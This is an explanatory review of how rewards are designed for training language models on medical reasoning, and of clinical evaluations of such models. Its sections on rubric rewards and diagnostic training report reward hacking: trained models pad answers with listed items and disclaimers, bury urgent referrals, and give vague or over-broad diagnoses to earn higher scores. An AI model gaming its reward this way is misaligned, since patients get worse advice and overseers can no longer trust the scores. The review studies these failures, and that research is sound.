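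Searching also can't find what the collection lacks, such as recent findings or facts about rare diseases. A model can also misuse a good source. Twelve doctors analysed errors by hand for *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), which warns that traces can contain factual errors even when they draw on external medical knowledge.

### How often the checkers are wrong

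Zheng and colleagues tested the checkers directly on 6,500 medical questions, each with a sound trace and a copy containing planted errors. Eighty-six doctors reviewed the material. When two doctors independently labelled the steps of the same altered traces, they agreed 84.7% of the time, so even expert labels are an imperfect standard.

The main score averages how well a checker recognises wrong steps and correct steps. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75.4%, among the 20 models that received only instructions. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B caught 40% of the wrong steps. The released Med-PRM model caught 84%, but its overall score of 56.1% implies that it also rejected more than half of the correct steps in the altered traces. Using it as a reward could teach a model to avoid correct reasoning.

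Zheng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on similar examples. The trained model caught 76% of the wrong steps, accepted 95% of the correct ones and raised a false alarm on only 2% of the sound traces. It found 97.5% of the altered numbers, but only 68.8% of the missed safety checks and 53.4% of the steps that skipped a prerequisite. A missing question about pregnancy is harder to notice than a wrong dose. The model may do worse in practice, because the planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make naturally.

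Zheng and colleagues' step scores were good, but using them to weight votes among 64 traces raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points over plain voting. Med-TIV's much larger gain with Qwen2.5 7B may therefore come mainly from checking the answer, though the two studies used different models to write the traces.

Fixed rules can sometimes replace a fallible judge in checking reasoning steps, though few bedside decisions follow such explicit rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes a system that assesses whether flaws in a medical study could have biased its results. Guidelines for this task specify the criteria and the order of decisions, so a program can check each step. Rewarding the steps gave an F1 score up to 6.5% higher than rewarding only the outcome. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

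### Rewards from a knowledge graph

A medical knowledge graph offers another automatic check. It stores facts as links, such as a drug that may treat a disease. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, had a language model write exam questions from chains of these links, so that each question came with a known path to its answer. During training, a program measured how many of the words for the path's entities appeared in the trace:

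$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\text{words in the trace} \cap \text{words in the path}|}{|\text{words in the path}|}$$

The path reward was 1.2 times the coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two of the path's words appeared, minus a penalty for repetition. A right answer added 0.1 and a wrong one subtracted 1.

Kansal and Jha fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on 19,660 questions, then used GRPO with this reward on another 5,000. The model scored 83.62% on 3,675 new questions, compared with 75.95% for a version fine-tuned on all 24,660. The training paths had one to three links, but the gain was largest, at 11.1 points, on questions with five links. This suggests that the model learned to combine facts in longer chains than those it was trained on.

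The path reward accounts for only part of the improvement. In tests with the 8B version, fine-tuning alone scored 70.9%, adding a reward for the answer raised this to 79.5%, and then adding the path reward raised it to 82.2%. The results also depended on which parameters reinforcement learning changed. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, while the successful reinforcement learning changed the whole model. When Kansal and Jha restricted reinforcement learning to the added parameters, the 8B model scored just 66.8%. Because the test questions came from the same kind of graph as the training questions, the gains may not carry over to other exams, let alone to patient care.

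The reward also scores the reasoning by matching words, without checking whether its statements are true. Changing "safe" to "dangerous" in a statement about a drug in pregnancy leaves the path words in the trace unchanged. A wrong answer with full coverage gets a reward of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a right answer without any of the path's words gets 0.1, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong answer if it compared the two.

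One published trace shows how an error can go undetected. A 17-year-old girl with bone cancer needs help to regain muscle, and the correct answer is that she would need contraception because some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus. The model chooses this answer but describes her as "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and would undermine the answer if it were true.

### Rewarding the form of good reasoning

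Gu, Zhou and colleagues designed Clinical-R1's reward to encourage accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness. For each response, it is

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 if the response gives the correct answer letter. The reasoning term is 1 if the response separates an intuitive first impression, a careful analysis and a conclusion, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency term is the share of relevant text, which discourages drifting into another language. No term checks medical facts, so a response with the correct letter and the required structure can earn the maximum reward of 12 even if every medical statement before the answer is false.

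Gu, Zhou and colleagues measure faithfulness only when they evaluate the trained model. They define it as the number of distinct claims that are relevant to the case, accurate and consistent with current care, and they use language models to count them. This measures how much correct medicine the response contains, but not whether the reasoning produced the answer. Comprehensiveness is a similar count of habits such as setting subgoals, going back to fix a mistake and checking the answer.

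| Qwen2.5 3B on MedQA | Accuracy | Accurate claims per response | Hallucinations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0% | 6.38 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary reward | 50.4% | 6.85 | 1.21 |
| Combined reward | 52.4% | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Distillation, then ordinary reward | 51.1% | 11.09 | 0.81 |
| Distillation, then combined reward (Clinical-R1) | 53.1% | 12.95 | 0.76 |

The combined reward did better than the ordinary one in every column. But most of the drop in hallucinations between the second row and the last came from first training the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the final model still made slightly more unsupported claims than the untrained one. Longer responses also have an advantage in the count of accurate claims, and the ordinary reward made responses much shorter.

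*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the checking into the reward. The model searches for documents before it answers, and its reasoning is called faithful if the retrieved evidence supports it. Another language model judges each step against up to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the step assesses the evidence and applies it to the patient. Training compares each step with others taken in a similar situation and adds the result, weighted by 0.05, to the usual advantage for the final answer.

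This raised average accuracy on seven tests from 41.0% with an answer-only reward to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Giving the whole response a single score for its reasoning barely helped (41.5% and 56.8%), so crediting the individual steps that deserve it seems important. More than half of the larger model's gain came from one test of medical calculations. Its scores on the evidence criteria also rose, but it had trained on those criteria and could have learned to write responses that the judge scores highly without using the evidence any better.

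Every step of a trace can be true without having influenced the answer, so even a perfect fact-checker couldn't show whether a step mattered. To find that out, researchers still have to change the step and see whether the answer changes. The labelling method from mathematics measures whether a step makes the right answer more likely, but it can give a good label to a false step that happens to help. Checking steps against documents catches more false ones.

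## Training with rubrics, calculators and simulated patients

Some researchers have replaced exam questions with training tasks closer to clinical work, such as calculating kidney function, advising a worried parent, or interviewing a patient before making a diagnosis. These tasks have no multiple-choice answer to check, so each needs another way to compute the reward.

### Calculations with a known answer

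Medical calculations are the easiest case, because a program can still check the result. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding et al., 2025) describes a training environment built from 629 clinical formulas and 80 scoring systems. For each case, a program picks a calculation, draws random values for the patient and computes the right answer. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final number is right and 0 otherwise. For formulas, any answer within 1% of the true value counts as right.

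One such formula, Cockcroft–Gault, estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. Doctors use it to set the doses of many drugs:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight in kg}}{72\times\text{creatinine in mg/dL}}$$

For women, the result is 15% lower. A 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 has a clearance of 70 ml per minute, so the program would accept anything from 69.3 to 70.7, which leaves room for rounding. A tolerance of 20% would reward real mistakes, such as omitting the reduction for women.

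Even a 1% error can matter if the dose changes at a cut-off. Suppose doctors halve a drug's dose when clearance falls below 30. If a patient's true value is 29.9, an answer of 30.1 earns the full reward but leads to twice the recommended dose. The formula gives only a rough estimate, so a careful doctor would treat this patient as borderline anyway. Larger errors all earn 0, so an answer that is 2% too high scores the same as one that is ten times too high, though the second is far more dangerous.

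A model is much less likely to guess the answer to a calculation than to a multiple-choice exam question, because a random number will rarely fall within 1% of the right one. A correct answer is therefore better evidence that the model used the right method. Clinical scores are easier to guess, since some scoring systems have only a few possible values.

Training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 25.4% to 40.8% on new, manually checked cases from the same generator. Mao and colleagues report that the model made far fewer errors in recalling formulas, but that unit conversion remained difficult. The 7-billion-parameter version gained only 2.5 points. It also improved from 9.7% to 11.5% on MedCalc-Bench, the older benchmark in which Ye and colleagues found many wrong labels. Its training included 17,000 ordinary mathematics problems, so the medical cases may not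 account for all of the improvement.

### Turning doctors' criteria into a reward

Most medical advice can't be expressed as a single number. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for judging the model's reply. A grader model checks the reply against each criterion, and a program combines the judgments into a score.

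Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such scores for training. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed mistake (a "pitfall") 0.9. The next table applies these weights to an invented rubric for the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, who this time asks a chatbot what to do.

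| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she needs prompt treatment from a clinician | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that fever or back pain needs urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Reminds her to mention any drug allergies | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests drinking plenty of water | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending ciprofloxacin or doxycycline | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

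Both responses earn the same reward, although only B would help her recognise a kidney infection. Response A makes up for the missing warning with two less important reminders.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than the formula. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

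| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped the model score better on free-text advice, which a reward for picking the right exam letter doesn't assess. Models could also write useful rubrics when given a good answer to work from, so developers may not need doctors to write every criterion. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on exam letters for comparison. GPT-4o-mini also both supplied the training rewards and graded the study's main HealthBench results, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

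### Higher scores, worse advice

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested that possibility. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader, then had three leading models recheck the verdicts. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the training grader newly judged as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

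The HealthBench scores are consistent with this. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the other model kept improving.

Both graders wrongly credited responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred advice that the responses never gave, and accepted related topics in place of the specific point. For the pregnant woman, a grader might accept "watch for complications" as a warning about fever and back pain. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit" and reports better results on medical tasks after adding explicit checks that the required information is present.

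A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three leading models as judges. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the response of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of the medical questions, but without them they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. A model can earn many of the points for inclusion by listing every possibility and adding standard warnings.

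*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal with a different model, Qwen3 4B. The study compares two HealthBench scores. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Practising clinicians wrote this second set, and the researchers kept it out of training.

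| Qwen3 4B | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 65.2% |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 32.1 | 26.0 | 62.6% |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 65.1% |

Responses became four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Cutting the responses by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the whole problem.

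The researchers found a more likely cause by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recalculating the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by mentioning one more item, even if it dropped its most important advice.

To fix this, they group related criteria and give credit only if a response meets all of them. If the rubric for the pregnant woman grouped prompt treatment, the urgent warning and the unsafe drugs, Response A would lose all 2.9 points for that group and score 0.26, while B would still score 0.74. Grouping the original criteria this way recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit for an error such as delaying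 urgent care.

Even so, the trained model scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. The researchers call this a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers leave out much of what the rubrics ask for. A language model assigned both scores, so it is uncertain how strongly doctors would prefer the shorter answers.

### Learning what to ask

Rubrics that grade a single reply don't teach a model to ask for information the patient hasn't offered. Rewarding only the outcome can discourage such questioning, as it did in Murphy and Saenz's simulated cases. When a high-risk patient had abdominal pain, the trained model typically asked one question and then chose hospital admission, which earned a reward of 0.17. Asking four questions and then choosing emergency treatment earned 0.83, but such patients were rare.

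Their November 2026 study compares the outcome reward with a dense reward, which also gives credit for useful steps along the way. The simulator has exact probabilities for each finding at each level of risk, so it can compute the uncertainty about the patient's risk, or entropy *H*, after every answer. The training reward is

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\sum_t (H_{t-1}-H_t)$$

where *U* is the value of the final action, *n* is the number of questions, and λ sets the credit for reducing uncertainty. Suppose an answer changes the odds between two risk levels from even to 90% in favour of one. Entropy falls by 0.37, so with λ = 0.2 the question earns 0.074 and costs 0.03. Repeating it would earn nothing and cost another 0.03.

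The next table gives results for the diagnostic task, scored without the extra credit. A case counts as solvable if at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best possible strategy's reward.

| Training | Average reward | Questions per case | Moderate-risk cases solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Dense reward | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |

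The dense reward improved the model's choice of questions, but the model still asked far fewer than the best strategy, which averaged 3.9. The gain on the 35 moderate-risk cases is the most useful evidence because the test included only two high-risk cases.

The right amount of credit depends on the task. On a blood-thinner dosing task, the model asked 1.2 questions per case with λ = 0.03, 2.7 with 0.1 and 4.1 with 0.2. The best strategy averaged 2.8. Even the best-calibrated setting didn't raise the average reward, because questions could improve these decisions only slightly. On a third task, renewing prescriptions, the model had learned to ask careful questions through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with either reward then made it ask fewer questions and lowered its reward on high-risk patients.

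This dense reward requires exact probabilities, which are available only in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward for pathology cases. The model lists possible diagnoses and requests tests, and it gets a bonus of 0.1 if another model judges that the tests would distinguish between those diagnoses. It also earns more for a short list with the correct diagnosis near the top. With the first-round setting, the correct diagnosis on a list of three earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third.

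During training, models learned to add rare diseases to every list and to give diagnoses so vague that they matched many conditions. To discourage vague answers, Hua and colleagues used a verifier that rejects an answer if it also matches most of the wrong diagnoses considered in the original case report. They report that the resulting 7-billion-parameter model included the right diagnosis in its initial list more often than much larger reasoning models did.

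### Practising whole consultations

Other groups have trained models on longer conversations. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from the Chinese company Baichuan. Baichuan-M2 paired a simulated patient, based on medical records, with a model that wrote rubrics for parts of the conversation. Baichuan-M3 divided the consultation into questioning, possible diagnoses, tests and final diagnosis, with separate rewards for each stage.

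ResidencyRL, which Google researchers published in August 2026, trains Gemini 3.5 Flash on complete consultations. The model interviews a simulated patient for up to 60 messages, then submits a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and notes. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill". The model learns that she started lisinopril two weeks earlier, which explains the swelling, only if it asks which pill she takes.

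Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the consultation out of 3 points. Management counts for a third, diagnosis for two-ninths, and history-taking, communication, notes and style for a ninth each. It then subtracts penalties, including 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for a dangerous action. Some training cases are adversarial, with patients who hide symptoms or resist advice. Gemini also subtracts 3 points if the model misses a warning sign in these cases. This would reduce an otherwise perfect score to zero, so the model can't make up for the error by doing well on other criteria.

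The researchers tested the model on 200 new adversarial cases from the same generator.

| Adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Took a dangerous action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Missed warning signs fell by 31% in relative terms, but the trained model still missed a warning sign in almost a third of these cases. Diagnosis improved less on ordinary cases, from 86.4% to 88.4%.

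Clinicians then blindly compared the two models' consultations in 97 cases that other clinicians had designed. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and for the completeness of its questions in 90.7%. They usually rated the two equal on factual accuracy. These results are more convincing than the automated scores because the model hadn't trained on these clinicians' judgements, although the patients were still simulated.

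CRAFT-MD, an outside benchmark with 1,273 cases, shows how this training differs from exam practice. It presents the same cases in several ways.

| What the model has to do | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full case and choose from options | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Read the full case and name the diagnosis | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Interview the patient and choose from options | 82.4% | 84.0% |
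| Interview the patient and name the diagnosis | 58.1% | 62.8% |

The model did not improve in the exam format, and it improved most where it had to find the facts and name the diagnosis itself. Liévin and colleagues caution that none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The gains of 4.2 and 6.5 points on two versions of another benchmark, AgentClinic, were not significant either. The trained model diagnosed 93.7% of the cases in the easiest format and 62.8% in the hardest, a remaining gap much larger than any of these gains.

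### Planning cancer treatment from real records

Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues replaced invented patients with the records of 950 people with colon cancer at the University of California, San Francisco. The model starts with a one-line summary, requests details from the record over a limited number of turns, and recommends a first treatment. A language model grades this work against what the patient's oncologist documented, giving up to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.4 if the model runs out of turns without a recommendation and minus 0.2 for a formatting error.

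Training with GRPO raised the average reward of Llama 3.1 8B on 142 held-out patients from 0.34 to 0.57. A variant that compares responses on each part of the reward separately raised it to 0.61. This separates responses with good questioning but poor treatment from those with poor questioning but good treatment. GPT-5.2, without this training, scored 0.51.

About two-thirds of the best Llama model's lead over GPT-5.2 came from the penalty for not finishing. GPT-5.2 gave a recommendation in 83% of attempts, compared with 99% for Llama. Llama's remaining advantage was in choosing the documented treatment, while GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on gathering information and reasoning. Training therefore seems to have taught the smaller model mainly to finish on time and match the hospital's treatment choices, rather than to reason better than GPT-5.2.

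Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the cases under the same rules and scored 0.57, while the best Llama model scored 0.60. The oncologists earned only 2.9 of the 5 points for treatment, probably in part because they made different but reasonable choices. A model trained on 665 patients from the same hospital has an advantage at predicting what the hospital's doctors wrote down, but that doesn't mean it chooses better treatment.

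### Models as patients and graders

Most of these experiments use a model or a program as the patient, a language model as the grader, or both.

| Study | Source of the patient's answers | Grader in training | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | No conversation; random values | Program | New cases from the same generator |
| Gunjal and colleagues | No conversation; written questions | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench |
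| Murphy and Saenz | Program | Fixed formula | New cases from the same simulator |
| Hua and colleagues | Real reports, with many test results written by a model | Qwen2.5 32B | Cases from other sources |
| Liévin and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Simulated cases, some designed and judged by clinicians |
| Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues | Real records | Language model | New patients from the same hospital |

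In ResidencyRL, Gemini models write the training cases, play the patient and the doctor, and grade the result. If these models share an error about how a disease begins, one can put it into the case, another can repeat it as the patient, and the grader can reward the trained model for a diagnosis based on it. Checks by other Gemini models may not catch the error. Liévin and colleagues found that their automated grader was biased in favour of the trained model.

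Tests that resemble the training data can hide such problems. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a model on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and testing it on the remaining 1,000, much as Gunjal and colleagues did in one experiment. A better score on those 1,000 may partly come from the model learning the kinds of criteria that HealthBench's physicians tend to write.

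Using a different grader for testing than for training helps only if the new grader is independent. Hua and colleagues graded their results with three stronger models. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, had also generated the simulated test results, another came from the same Qwen family as the training grader, and only GPT-5 had neither connection. A human expert graded 50 of the 386 test cases.

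## Clinician-graded cases and studies with real patients

Having doctors judge a model's diagnoses, ideally for real patients, is a more independent test than using simulated patients or grader models. The few studies that do this give the best evidence on whether reasoning models have clinical skill beyond exams, but most tested models that are now one or two years old.

### Published cases and emergency records

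*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models in several experiments. In one, o1-preview wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions, for each of 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, without any options to choose from. Two doctors graded the lists and found the correct diagnosis on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. On 70 cases previously used to test GPT-4, o1-preview named the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

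The model might have read some of these cases during training. It found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training cutoff and in 73.5% of the later ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there were only 34 later cases (inferred from the percentages), too few to rule out that memorization helped.

Emergency records are a better test because they are private and nobody has edited them for teaching. The researchers used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1, GPT-4o and two senior doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other senior doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

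| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 identified the problem in 51 patients, while the two doctors identified it in 42 and 38. The study found significant differences at the first two time points. By admission, when o1 and the doctors had more information, o1 identified the problem in only two more patients than the better doctor.

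The blinding mostly worked. The two graders answered "can't tell" for 83.6% and 94.4% of the lists. The first grader correctly identified the source of 15.2%, and so was nearly always right when they guessed. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, which makes small differences between o1 and the doctors hard to interpret.

Both doctors compared with o1 specialised in internal medicine and worked from the same text as the model, so the result doesn't show that o1 is better than an emergency doctor who can see how ill the patient looks. Emergency doctors also have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions often matter more than the exact diagnosis. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, says the model would probably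 have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

The smaller experiments gave mixed results. o1-preview got a perfect score for presenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors, but that scale grades only the written account. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, while doctors in an earlier study had scored 34% with conventional resources and 41% with GPT-4. On six older diagnostic cases, its lead over GPT-4 and over doctors wasn't significant. It also didn't list significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor should consider first. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint, claimed superhuman ability in all of its experiments. The published title no longer claims superhuman performance, which seems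 right given these results.

### Why another study found weak differential diagnoses

Two weeks before the *Science* paper, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, revealing each case in stages. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the information. But when the models had to give a differential diagnosis early on, their failure rates often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on one answer too soon.

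Differences in scoring probably explain most of the conflict. In the emergency experiment, a list of five conditions passed if one of them was right or very close. Rao and colleagues used questions with several correct options and failed any answer that missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. If a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, a list with that clot and four less likely conditions would pass in the emergency experiment. It would fail under Rao and colleagues' scoring if it left out another condition in the answer key, such as a heart attack, or added one that the key excluded.

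Under all-or-nothing scoring, a fairly good list can count as a failure. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would fail the whole question 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Rao and colleagues also report an accuracy score that appears to give partial credit. On that measure, the models' overall scores ranged from 81% to 90%, and scores for differential diagnosis were about 21 points lower than those for final diagnosis.

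The remaining gap may come more from the task than from the models, since a final diagnosis is easier once test results are available. In the emergency records, o1 gained 14 points between triage and admission, and the doctors gained 24 and 20. Rao and colleagues had no doctors answer their questions, so their study can't show whether doctors would have done better on the early questions.

Model version explains less of the conflict, because Rao and colleagues tested o1 too, along with newer models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. But they left reasoning off wherever a model offered the choice, which may have lowered some scores. Medical students graded the responses, with one student per response, which may have added some error.

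Concern about early diagnosis is still warranted. In the *Science* paper, o1-preview had no clear advantage over doctors on "cannot-miss" conditions, the measure closest to what Rao and colleagues tested. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* also found a weakness in newer models on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on matching questions, but on patient cases even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. The study compared the models with only one expert in one specialty, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

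### Open questions graded by doctors

*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on 162 MMLU-Pro questions, each with and without the answer options. Doctors on the research team graded the free-text answers and accepted clear synonyms.

| Model | With ten options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
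| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.4% | 80.9% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 88.9% | 1.8 |

Neither drop was statistically significant, but with only 162 questions, DeepSeek-R1's could still be real. Blind guessing among ten options would account for about 2 points of DeepSeek-R1's drop and 1 point of Gemini's. The average drop in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests was much larger, partly because their questions had fewer options. Bajwa and colleagues also ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and asked for citations, so the models may have been able to look up medical facts or even the questions themselves, which are public.

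The doctors judged that 17 of Gemini's 18 wrong answers to the open questions were clinically reasonable, for example because guidelines had changed or another treatment was equivalent. Counting all 17 as correct would raise Gemini's score to 161 out of 162. That may be too generous, because each doctor reviewed only half of the answers and a plausible answer is easier to defend after seeing the model's reasons for it. But the result suggests that for the strongest models, the answer key can cause more of the apparent errors than the model's medical mistakes do.

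### Patients before a clinic visit

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had patients at a Boston primary care clinic chat with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it. The analysis included 98 patients, and *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026.

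The researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that this diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and among its first seven in 90%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the clinic's doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis.

Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE did well considering that it couldn't examine the patients or see their full records, but the doctors could use its interviews, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. A study this small could also miss a real difference in safety.

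According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they noted one hallucination and gave clinical clarifications in five cases. One clinician worried that a mention of lymphoma had made a patient anxious. Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE first, so the claim in that title needs a further trial.

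The clinic also chose lower-risk patients. They were English-speaking adults with a single complaint, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The study excluded patients with mental health problems or known pregnancies, so the woman with the bladder infection couldn't have taken part.

### When doctors and patients use the advice

A model that diagnoses well by itself may still do little for a doctor who ignores its good advice or accepts its bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of how doctors respond to bad advice, which Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group.

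The doctors who received flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Wang and colleagues, who studied unanimous wrong answers, report the difference as 14 percentage points. Training in using AI evidently didn't fully protect these doctors. An explanation that hides what drove the model's answer could make such errors even harder to catch.

This doesn't mean that AI advice is harmful overall, because the other group received correct advice, not none. The difference therefore combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones. If good advice raises a doctor's score by *b* points and bad advice lowers it by *h*, consulting the model helps on average when its error rate *e* satisfies

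$$e < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If good advice added 4 points and bad advice subtracted 12, for example, the model would have to be wrong less than a quarter of the time to help on average. Whether it helped at a given hospital would depend on how often it erred on that hospital's patients, which exam scores don't measure.

A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, enrolled 72 doctors to test ways to reduce automation bias. The registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences describes reminders of the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. It lists ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models. Such a signal can help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

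The largest trial in ordinary care took place in 16 clinics in Kenya and covered nearly 10,000 patient visits. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red alert. One clinician got a yellow alert with advice to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

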